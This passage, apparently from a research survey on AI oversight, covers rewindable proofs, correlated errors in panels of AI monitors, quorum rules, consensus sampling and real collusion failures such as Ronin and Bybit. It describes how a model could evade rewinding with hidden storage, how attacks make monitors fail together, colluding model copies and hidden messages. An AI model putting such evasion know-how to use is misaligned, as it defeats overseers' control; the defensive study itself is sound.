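The test is weak evidence about realistic oversight, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They selected 50 images for which the smallest computation was robust. The views were random, whereas debaters would have chosen them strategically. For a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about 80 views itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose its next questions. These computations did neither. The prover was also an ordinary program. Guan and colleagues did not count the work of saving and restoring its state, but for a large model each restoration means copying a lot of data.

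### Memory that survives the rewind

The guarantee fails if the model can access any storage that the overseer does not rewind. Suppose the model in the map example writes "second and third regions" to a file when the overseer asks about that border. After the rewind it reads the file, gives a matching colour, and passes the test every time. Guan and colleagues explicitly limit their definition of soundness to provers whose answers after a rewind cannot depend on anything that happened after the saved state.

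For an AI agent, the storage could be a notes file, a shared code repository, an account with an outside service or a cache on the server that runs it. An overseer would have to restore each of these or cut the model off from it. The saved state must also include the random numbers the model uses, so that it behaves the same way when the overseer repeats a question.

The oracle can also act as hidden memory. In the formal model, an oracle's answer to a question doesn't depend on what it was asked before. But a human expert remembers earlier questions, and a database may log searches. If the AI model can consult either one after its state is saved, it could leave traces there and find them after the rewind.

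Rewinding does not erase what a model learned in training, and a rewindable proof does not require it to. The soundness error already covers any plan made beforehand, including the unspoken coordination between runs that concerned Buhl and colleagues.

### What the second debater contributes

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in another October paper, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, that some debates do not need a second debater. In these debates, the honest opponent follows a known procedure that runs in a realistic amount of time, so the verifier can run it itself and question the first debater directly. The debate then becomes a single-prover proof with the same soundness error.

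The verifier then has to do the opponent's work as well as its own. In these debates, the second debater does computation that the verifier would otherwise have to do, and the verifier can rely on that computation only if the debater is honest. The result does not cover debates in which the honest opponent needs an unrealistic amount of computing time. It also does not help an overseer whose only available opponent is a trained model, because running the model oneself does not make it follow the honest procedure.

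Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way to verify computations that are not robust. The oracle adds a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can check but only the oracle can produce. The model then proves that it holds a complete record of the computation in which every answer carries a valid signature. Changing any answer would invalidate its signature. This method needs neither an honest opponent nor rewinding, but it relies on cryptography, and the overseer has to trust whoever signs the answers, such as a laboratory that signs its test results. The oracle also has to answer every query the computation makes, so the method saves the overseer's time but not that of a human expert who serves as the oracle.

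The robust protocols have a related difficulty. They guarantee that an honest model always passes, but they assume it can consult the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a person with little time, the model would have to predict most of the answers. A model that predicted correctly 99% of the time would match the person on all 90 spot checks only about 40% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but would then have to account for them when calculating the soundness error.

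### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. They argue that many should be, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few human errors means little. They also suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Tasks that aggregate many judgements are the best candidates. A few answers usually do not change whether most of the evidence supports a hypothesis, or whether a model's average score on a test exceeds some level. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the case at hand, so a claim about an average can qualify as long as the true value is not too close to the threshold.

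Searching for a single serious fault is not robust. Suppose a change to the payment software has 10,000 lines, and a person would judge whether each line is safe. The change is safe only if every line is. If one line switches off the transfer log, one false answer out of 10,000 turns the verdict from unsafe to safe. A random sample of 90 lines would include that line less than 1% of the time.

Simple redundancy makes this worse. If 101 people judge every line, the model has to falsify 51 answers about the bad line to change the majority, but those are only about 0.005% of the 1,010,000 answers. At that level, a single run of the protocol would need about 36,000 human judgements, more than one person would make by reading every line. Majority votes protect against errors scattered over many questions, but a dishonest model can concentrate its false answers on the bad line.

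An overseer could look for a different way to compute the verdict, so that one hidden fault would affect many separate judgements. Running the software on thousands of simulated transfers may do this, since nearly all of them would reveal a missing log. This test would not help with a fault that appears only for one account number.

All of these protocols also require the overseer to know which computation it wants the model to perform, even if the overseer could never carry it out itself. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody knows how to do remain an open problem. For example, the overseer has no procedure for deciding whether a new line of research will lead to safe AI systems, so there is nothing for a single prover to prove.

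## Models that fail together without colluding

When nobody can write down the computation that would settle a question, an overseer can still ask several models for their judgement and follow the majority. But models that neither cheat nor coordinate can all be wrong about the same case. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a panel of models that reviews changes to a company's computer systems. An operator asks to let an account write to a part of the system that it could previously only read. Every model examines the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs its own vote, and enough of them approve the change. But the change removes a separation the company needs between two parts of the system.

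He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem. A quorum is the number of votes that an approval needs. They call a participant honest if it follows the voting rules, whether or not its judgement is right. A corruption threshold counts mistakes as well as malice, so a panel can exceed it even if none of its models has bad aims.

### What a shared cause does to a majority

Suppose five monitors each give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err at once, which has probability

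10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something misleads all five monitors, such as a false record that they all read. If each monitor still errs in 10% of cases overall, it errs in about 8.2% of the other cases. The majority is then wrong in about 2.5% of all cases, made up of the 2% where all five are misled and a further 0.5% from unrelated errors. That is nearly three times as often as before, although each monitor is just as accurate.

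| | Unrelated errors | Shared cause in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| Majority of nine | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| Majority of a very large panel | close to 0 | 2% |

Adding monitors removes unrelated errors but not shared ones. Shared errors also make unanimity less informative. If errors are unrelated, only about one in 850 of the majority's wrong verdicts is unanimous. With the shared cause, about four in five are unanimous, so an overseer who treats a 5–0 vote as especially safe will miss most of the errors.

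The shared cause need not mislead every monitor. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general model, in which a shared failure only raises each voter's chance of erring. If it raises that chance to 80% in the same 2% of cases, and each monitor's overall error rate stays at 10%, a majority of five still errs in about 2.4% of cases. When the shared failure occurs, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, so the overseer would do better to ask one monitor, which is wrong 80% of the time.

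Five monitors that colluded in 2% of cases and otherwise erred separately would produce the same figures, so the overseer could not tell the two panels apart by counting wrong verdicts. However, the 2% is an average over ordinary cases. An attacker who knows what misleads the panel can make its members fail together every time, and so can an agent with that knowledge whose actions the panel reviews.

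### How alike models' mistakes are

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption experimentally and found that separately written versions can fail on the same inputs.

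Language models have a lot in common, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even if they came from different companies.

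Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people with separate educations would probably also agree on them more often than chance. Accuracy can distort the comparison as well. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce:

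similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agree in 91% of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, and they err together in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. For questions with several options, Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as disagreement and account for each model's confidence. They found that, by this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

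They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The effect weakened but remained after they controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller model from its own family as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

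A judge that shares a false belief will accept it from anyone, but an overseer who saw only these marks might suspect the judge of protecting a peer, as the critics protected theirs. Varying the stated author and the consequences for the author, as in the earlier test, can help separate the two explanations, because a shared mistake would leave the marks unchanged.

### Why pairs of models are not enough

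Most of these measurements compare two models at a time, so they cannot show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose a panel of three monitors, A, B and C, checks four bad payments. The table shows which monitors wrongly approve each payment in two such panels.

| Bad payment | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

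In both panels, each monitor errs on two of the four payments and each pair errs together on exactly one, so every measure based on pairs is the same for both. Yet a majority vote approves three bad payments in one panel and only one in the other. Requiring unanimous approval would let through none in the former and one in the latter.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this in general and argued for measuring how often every model is wrong at once. No vote can be right in those cases, because it can only return an answer that some model gave. Chen reported in June that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

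In September Chen withdrew the finding. According to the correction, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), all 17 cases were evaluation errors. In 16, the grading was defective, for example because the reference answer was in a form that no response could match. In the other, an answer had been cut short. The corrected count is 0 of 330. On science questions without answer options, the count fell from 10 of 79 to 0 of 54, mostly because questions that made no sense without their options were discarded.

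The mathematical argument still holds, but the evidence now suggests that questions on which every model fails are rare. However, a count of 0 in 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a panel of three or five models would fail together more often than all 67 would. Also, nobody chose the questions to mislead the models.

Other studies of correlated errors may have a similar problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from cases where the grader rejected a right answer or where the question or its reference solution was faulty. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same right answer and be marked wrong. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from such cases, so faulty keys could partly explain the finding that accurate models make the same mistakes.

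### When different models do help

A panel of different models works best when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 hard competition problems, the most common of the twelve answers was right 36.7% of the time. Four models from different developers also solved each problem separately, and the answer this panel favoured was right 56.7% of the time, the best that any method of choosing among the twelve could have done. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance.

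The panel helped because wrong answers to an open problem usually differ, so they rarely outvote the right one. None of the 60 hardest competition problems led all four models to the same wrong answer. This happened on 3% of the science questions, and on 14% of a broader set with ten options each. Liu describes the risk as

P(all give the same wrong answer) = sᴹ × P(all are wrong),

where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer.

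Suppose four models are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. In Liu's model, all four are wrong in about 2% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors were unrelated. If s is one half, they give the same wrong answer in only about 0.12% of cases. But a monitor that can only approve or refuse has just one way of being wrong, so s is 1 and all four give the same wrong answer in about 2% of cases. The results on competition mathematics are therefore too optimistic a guide to panels of monitors.

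An overseer could ask each monitor for more than a verdict, such as the account number the payment should go to. Monitors that erred for different reasons would then often give different answers. This conflicts with the advice to limit monitors to yes-or-no answers, which leave less room for hidden messages. An overseer has to decide whether undetected errors or hidden messages are the greater danger.

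When models choose from a few fixed options, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but nobody could tell which one was right without an answer key.

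### How many honest monitors may be wrong

He and Yu try to repair the numerical threshold by allowing separately for honest mistakes. Suppose a panel has n monitors, of which at most f are corrupted. At most e of the others wrongly approve a bad action, and at most u of them fail to approve a good one, because they refuse it, run out of time or give an unusable answer. A bad action can then get up to f + e approvals, and a good one will get at least n − f − u. The number of approvals required must therefore be more than f + e and at most n − f − u. With ten monitors and f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, any requirement from five to seven approvals works. If e rises to 6, no number works.

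Since honest mistakes have no fixed maximum, He and Yu set e so that the number of mistakes exceeds it only with some small probability. Suppose the overseer of the five monitors above accepts a 1% chance that more than e of them err together. If the errors are unrelated, e can be 2, because three or more monitors err together in only 0.86% of cases. With the shared cause, all five err together in 2% of cases, so e has to be 5 and no voting rule works, even though the average error rate is 10% in both panels. An additional monitor therefore helps only if it makes it less likely that many monitors err at once, which the overseer has to measure on real cases.

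### Listing who may fail together

A single number also treats all groups of the same size alike. If monitors A, B and C run on the same base model and D and E on two others, A, B and C are much more likely to fail together than A, D and E. A fail-prone system is a list of the sets of parties that may fail together, here {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer characterised which of these lists MPC can tolerate, and Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter used such lists for services that run on several machines. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

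The rule is to approve only if no listed set contains all the approvers. With the five monitors above, approvals from A, B and C are not enough, because one shared fault could explain all three, but approvals from A and D are enough, because no single listed failure could explain both.

If all the monitors that fail belong to one listed set, the rule never approves a bad action, because at least one approver must have judged correctly. It also never blocks a good action, provided that no two listed sets together contain every monitor. Without that condition, the monitors that judged correctly could all belong to another listed set, and their approval would not be enough.

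Any other rule also needs the condition that no two of the listed sets, each containing monitors that might fail together, cover all the monitors. Suppose one listed set contains A and B, another contains C and D, and there are no other monitors. A and B refuse a payment while C and D approve it. Either the payment is good and A and B have failed, or it is bad and C and D have failed. The votes are the same in both situations, so any rule gets one of them wrong. If the list contains every set of t monitors, the condition becomes the familiar requirement that the number of monitors, n, exceed 2t.

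### A grid of models and sources

Monitors can share a fault because they run on related models or because they read the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), also by He and Yu, points out that models from different developers may count as a single point of failure if they judge the same evidence. An overseer can vary both the models and the evidence by arranging nine monitors in a grid. To check a payment, for example, each of three model families could supply three monitors, one reading only the invoice, one only the company's accounts and one only the supplier's website.

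Suppose the overseer wants to survive the failure of one whole family and one whole source at the same time. If family A and the invoice fail, the verdicts on a bad payment look like this:

| | Invoice | Accounts | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | approves | approves | approves |
| Family B | approves | refuses | refuses |
| Family C | approves | refuses | refuses |

Five of the nine monitors are wrong (three in the row and three in the column, with one in both), so a majority vote approves the payment. The rule based on the list rejects it, because the five approvers are exactly the monitors in one family plus those in one source.

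If the payment is good and the same five monitors wrongly refuse it, only four approve it. These four span two families and two sources, so a failure of one family and one source can't explain all four approvals, and the rule approves the payment. Two such failures can never cover the whole grid, because two rows and two columns always leave out at least one monitor.

Five approvals may therefore be too few in one case while four are enough in another, so a simple count cannot work. Giving some monitors more weight does not help. Each monitor belongs to five of the nine combinations of a family and a source, so the combinations contain 5/9 of the total weight on average, and at least one must contain that much or more. If the monitors in that combination wrongly approve a bad payment, they outweigh the monitors that would be left to approve a good one.

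This advantage depends on the size of the grid. With four families and four sources, the same kind of failure affects only seven of 16 monitors, so an ordinary majority works. In every case the guarantee depends on the list being right, which is again a trust assumption.

### The payment-approval study

Zanolini tested whether real monitors fail in such patterns. The monitors had to approve or refuse invented payments whose correct details were known. Each of the twelve monitors was a small model from one of four families (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) that checked one of three sources (the invoice, the accounting record or the supplier's portal). Zanolini used many different attacks to try to make them approve frauds or refuse correct payments, and recorded which monitors each attack fooled on at least half of the payments it targeted. Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and the criteria for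 success before querying any model.

A pilot with 2,200 test cases put all the fooled sets into one list. Together, two of those sets covered all twelve monitors, so by the condition above no rule could work. But both sets consisted of monitors that had refused correct payments, so neither could have approved a fraud.

Zanolini therefore kept separate lists for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The condition is then easier to meet, because it only requires that no set from one list combined with a set from the other includes every monitor. Suppose that any one of four monitors might wrongly approve and any two might wrongly refuse. A single list would fail the condition, because it would contain two pairs that together include all four monitors. With separate lists, requiring two approvals works, because a fraudulent payment gets at most one approval and a correct payment gets at least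 two.

A second study tested this approach on 6,560 new cases. The sets of monitors that wrongly approved frauds were exactly the three groups that read the same source. The sets that wrongly refused correct payments were much larger, with eight to ten monitors from several families and all three sources. This suggested approving a payment if its approvers have read at least two sources between them.

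| Approval rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote, weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The two-source rule and the best vote each let through about 0.1% of frauds. The other rules' percentages are high because most of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so they do not predict how often those rules would block a company's payments on an ordinary day.

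The two-source rule did well on average, but the panel failed the worst-case test. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments, and the two that still approved them both read the invoice. A different attack could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule for these twelve monitors could handle both attacks. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so.

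Adding a thirteenth monitor repaired the panel. This monitor was a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares a payment's details with the accounting record. It still approved correct payments under the attack that had broken the panel, so the approvers had again read two sources. With this panel, the condition held against every attack in the main test. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%. Zanolini had planned this comparison in advance too.

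In the study, whether two monitors read the same source predicted well how often attacks fooled both (a rank correlation of 0.70). Whether they came from the same family did not predict this (0.01), and neither did how often they erred together when nobody was attacking (−0.11). Small models made few errors on ordinary payments, so the last figure rests on little data. Even so, it is a reason not to use studies such as Kim and colleagues' to infer which monitors an attacker could fool together.

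Larger models did not remove the dependence on sources. In a further test that Zanolini had not planned, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons when they read the same source. On this task, having three of the strongest available models read the same source was no better than having one of them read it.

### What the list has to include for collusion

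A fail-prone system records only which monitors may fail together, whether through a shared fault or collusion. An overseer who suspects certain models of collusion can add them to the list as a set. The two-source rule, however, is safe only if wrong approvals are confined to monitors that read the same source, as they were in Zanolini's experiments. If two copies of a model read different sources and both deliberately approve a bad payment, the rule lets it through.

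To guard against this, the overseer can list each family together with each source, as in the grid. Zanolini's second study included the resulting rule, which let through almost no frauds but blocked 20.6% of correct payments. Protecting against a whole family approving frauds blocked far more correct payments than protecting against a false source. If models from every family might favour the same bad action, as the peer-preservation experiments suggest for some tasks, the list has to include the set of all the models. No rule for that panel can then be both safe and useful, and the overseer needs a different kind of monitor.

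A rule engine can fill that role only when it has something definite to compare. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a table with the same fields, three rule engines could do the whole job without a language model. A rule engine cannot determine whether a change to the payment software is harmful or whether a contract clause is fair. On such questions even correct monitors may disagree, and the theory then requires that no three of the listed sets together cover the panel. The payment study did not test this harder case.

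### Consensus sampling

An overseer may want several models to produce an answer, not just vote on one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this without judging whether the answer is safe. This matters for harms that inspection may miss, such as a hidden message or a well-disguised flaw in code. The algorithm relies on language models assigning a probability to every possible response. The overseer assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, without having to know which, and chooses a maximum number of attempts, R.

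1. The algorithm picks one of the k models at random and takes a response from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly that response.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it does not accept, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it gives no answer.

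Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third writes a particular piece of harmful code 90% of the time. Each safe model would write it once in 10,000 times. The algorithm draws this code in about 30% of attempts and accepts it with probability 0.0001/0.30, or about one time in 3,000. An attempt therefore ends with the harmful code once in 10,000 times, the same as if a safe model had written the response. The algorithm always accepts a response that all three models give the same probability.

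Over R attempts, the risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. In the example, ten attempts give a bound of one in 1,000. The guarantee holds for any definition of an unsafe response, even if the other k − s models collude. It also means that those models can communicate at most log₂(R + 1) bits through a response, which is about 3.5 bits for ten attempts.

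However, the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to each response. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for ten attempts. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

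For long responses the overlap may be tiny, because two models that agree on the substance rarely choose the same words. One-word verdicts overlap much more, but the bound on risk may then be useless. If the safe models each approve a bad action 10% of the time, ten attempts give a bound of 100%. Kalai and colleagues therefore intend the method for harms that a safe model would hardly ever cause by accident. They also warn that the risk can build up over repeated use.

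Agreement between the models also does not protect against a fault they share. If all three models had learned the same insecure way of checking a password from the same public code, each would give it a high probability, and the algorithm would probably accept it on the first attempt.

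## How deployed systems justify non-collusion, and where it failed

A corruption threshold, or a list of monitors that may fail together, has to be justified by reasons from outside the protocol. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, Internet Architecture Board, RFC 9614, 2024) states that no technical measure in a protocol can currently guarantee that two parties are not colluding. Even parties that never contact each other may both pass data to a third, who can combine it. People who run systems that assume non-collusion therefore rely on facts about the parties, such as their interests, owners and contracts, where their machines are, and what they would lose by cheating.

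### Conflicting interests: the sugar beet auction

In January 2008, Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts in an auction without a human auctioneer. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beets, bought them from several thousand farmers under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. After the EU cut its support for beet growing, the contracts had to be moved to the farms where production was most profitable. Each bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auction had to find the price at which supply met demand.

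Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* why no single party could run the Danish sugar beet auction. The bids revealed how productive each farm was, and Danisco, the sugar processor, could have used this information when it renegotiated the farmers' contracts. But Danisco also administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so it would not leave the auction to the growers' association, DKS. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been expensive, and Danisco and DKS would still have had to agree on its security rules.

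The designers divided the auctioneer's work among three servers, one each for Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that built the system. They used Shamir's secret sharing with a threshold of one, so the shares on a single server revealed nothing about a bid, but combining the shares from any two would have revealed every bid. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about half an hour.

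Danisco and DKS had a good reason not to pool their shares, because DKS represented the farmers whose bids would have been exposed. SIMAP had no such conflict of interest with either of them, so the farmers had to trust that its researchers had little use for the bids and a reputation to protect. All three also had a reason to avoid learning the bids, since none wanted to be responsible for storing sensitive data. Bogetoft and colleagues describe the protocol as a way to "choose not to know" such data.

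The protocol protected only against passive corruption, because none of the three parties seriously suspected the others of sabotage. Although the parties were separate, their servers were laptops on one local network, running software from SIMAP, so a flaw in that software could have exposed the bids on all three.

The designers relied on the effort of cheating to deter bidders. A dishonest farmer would have had to take apart the program that submitted bids and write a replacement, and Bogetoft and colleagues judged this too unlikely to justify the extra computation needed to prevent it. An AI agent that can analyse a program in minutes would need much less effort, so the same judgement might not hold for an auction in which agents bid.

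### Separate organisations and separate machines: private statistics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US health authorities wanted to know how many phones had warned their owners of a possible exposure, without learning which phones. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a system for this based on Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh had designed in 2017. Each phone splits its answer into two shares and sends them to different servers. The first share is a random number, and the second is the answer minus that number. With arithmetic modulo 11, three phones might send these shares:

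| | Answer (1 = warning shown) | Share for first server | Share for second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Phone B | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Phone C | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Each server publishes only its total. The totals add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so two phones showed a warning. Each phone also proves that its answer is 0 or 1, so no phone can add more than 1 to the count.

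The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, ran one of the two servers, and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other. The MITRE Corporation combined the totals. Apple and Google collected the encrypted shares from phones and removed identifying details such as internet addresses before passing them on.

Two servers that pooled their shares could have read every phone's report. The phones added noise before splitting their answers, but at the setting Apple and Google give, a phone changed each bit with probability 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about one in 3,000, so colluding servers would have seen almost exactly the true answers. To learn whose phone had sent a report, they would also have needed help from Apple or Google.

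Even people who run the same system can mean different things by non-collusion. Apple and Google assume that the organisations running the two servers will not collude. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), an account of ISRG's experience, takes non-collusion to mean that no single organisation controls both servers. An outsider can check who controls each server from ownership records and account settings, but two separate organisations can still collude.

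Control also depends on who owns the machines. The engineers put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's, so neither cloud provider could reassemble the answers. This took considerable extra work. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's. Geoghegan notes that a mistake in any of the settings could leave a security hole.

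The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is turning this design into a general standard. In the October draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) warn operators against any common dependency that would let a single vendor reconstruct the measurements.

They also state that privacy requires only one of the two servers to be honest, whereas a correct result requires both. If each server independently has a 90% chance of being honest, privacy holds with probability 99%, but the total is guaranteed to be correct with probability only 81%. Adding a third such server would raise the probability of privacy to 99.9% and lower that of a guaranteed correct total to about 73%. An overseer who mainly wants correct verdicts therefore can't assume that splitting the work among more organisations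 helps. It helps if each organisation can check the whole case and block it, as on a panel of monitors that must all approve.

### Law and contract

Kühlewind and colleagues suggest three ways to make collusion less likely. The parties can sign agreements not to log or share data, with audits to check that they comply. The protocol can make sharing harder. The designer can also add parties, so that an attacker needs more of them.

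One example is Oblivious HTTP, which sends web requests through two intermediaries, a relay and a gateway. The relay can identify the sender but can't read the request, while the gateway can read the request but can't identify the sender. If the operators of the two collude, they can match every request to its sender.

Commenting on an early draft of the document, Bertola (2022) argued in *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning* that the contract may be between the wrong parties. In the deployments Bertola had seen, the maker of the device or browser chose the intermediaries, and the two operators who must not collude had a contract with each other. Kühlewind had replied that a user might instead have a contract with the relay's operator, who would then want to keep the user's trust. Bertola doubted that someone who buys the cheapest gadget from an unknown brand trusts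 everyone the brand does business with.

The published version still recommends agreements between the entities involved. Such an agreement does little when both operators want to share data, because neither will enforce it against the other. It protects the user only if somebody else can enforce it, or if an independent auditor reports to the user. Bertola's objection also applies to adding parties, because each new intermediary is another company that might not act in the user's interest.

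### Whose threshold it is

The person who chooses a threshold need not be the person who suffers if it is wrong. Ordinary server-based MPC requires all clients to accept the same servers and the same threshold, so a distrustful client must either take a risk that others consider acceptable or stay out. Scafuro and Verber (2025), in *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC*, let each client choose its own. They give an example with three clients:

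| Client | Chosen servers | Corrupt servers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | AWS, Azure | 1 |
| Bob | Google, IBM, Red Hat | 2 |
| Charlie | Google, Azure, Oracle | 1 |

Suppose every server except AWS is corrupt. Alice's data stays private, apart from what the result reveals, because only one of her two servers is corrupt. Bob and Charlie lose their privacy because all of their servers are corrupt. Each client's privacy depends on whether its assumption about its own servers holds.

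The example also shows how easily a client can miscount independent parties. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so if IBM is dishonest, the two companies account for both of the dishonest parties Bob can tolerate, and he depends entirely on Google.

This flexibility adds substantial overhead. Alice can't rely on servers that Bob and Charlie chose, so the six servers have to run a protocol that tolerates five corrupt ones. The arrangement also protects only privacy. If Bob's servers are all corrupt, they can replace his input, which may make the result wrong for everyone.

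People affected by an AI system may disagree about its overseers in the same way. The payment company might trust the developer of its reviewer, while its bank does not, and a regulator might trust only a model it has tested itself. They must share one verdict on each change, but each could appoint a monitor, and the company could deploy only the changes that all three monitors approve. Each party would then need to trust only its own monitor to keep bad changes out. However, if each monitor independently refuses 5% of good changes, together they block about 14%.

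### Three thresholds that failed

Failures of non-collusion are usually hard to document, because two servers can pool their data without leaving a trace in the protocol. Cryptocurrency is an exception, because anyone can see the transfers. Many services protect large sums by requiring a threshold number of people or machines to sign before money can move. In each of the following cases, the signatures were valid and the cryptography worked.

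| | Nominal protection | What an attacker had to control | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | signatures from 5 of 9 validators | one company's systems | about $620 million |
| Multichain, July 2023 | shares of each key on separate servers | reportedly one person's cloud account | more than $125 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | signatures from three people | the web page they all used | about $1.5 billion |

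Ronin was the blockchain of the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, held players' deposits. Nine validators signed withdrawals, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. According to the company's account, another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021, when traffic was heavy, the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used its four keys and the old permission to produce the five signatures needed for a withdrawal. The company noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw funds. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

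The assumed limit on the number of corrupted parties failed. An attacker needed five validators, but Sky Mavis controlled four, so corrupting Sky Mavis and any one other party was enough from the start. The forgotten permission meant that corrupting Sky Mavis alone was enough.

Multichain, another bridge, used MPC to divide its signing keys so that no server held a whole key. In July 2023, more than $125 million left its bridges without explanation. A week later, the team said that Chinese police had detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May, and that the servers with the key shares ran under his personal cloud account. The statement did not establish who had moved the money. But if it was accurate, the separation between the servers had never existed, and a higher threshold would have made no difference. Users could not have seen this on the blockchain, because a signature looks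 the same whether many people produce it or one person holds all the shares.

At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers really were different people with their own keys, and none of them was working for the attackers. But they all prepared and approved transfers through the same web page, which came from an outside supplier, Safe. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. The altered page showed the signers a routine transfer, while the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

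The signers' failures were not independent, because they all relied on the same page. A fourth signer using that page would probably have signed too, just as monitors that read the same false source failed together in Zanolini's payment study. A signer who had decoded the transaction with different software could have seen that it differed from what the page showed.

### Who would own, train and host an AI overseer

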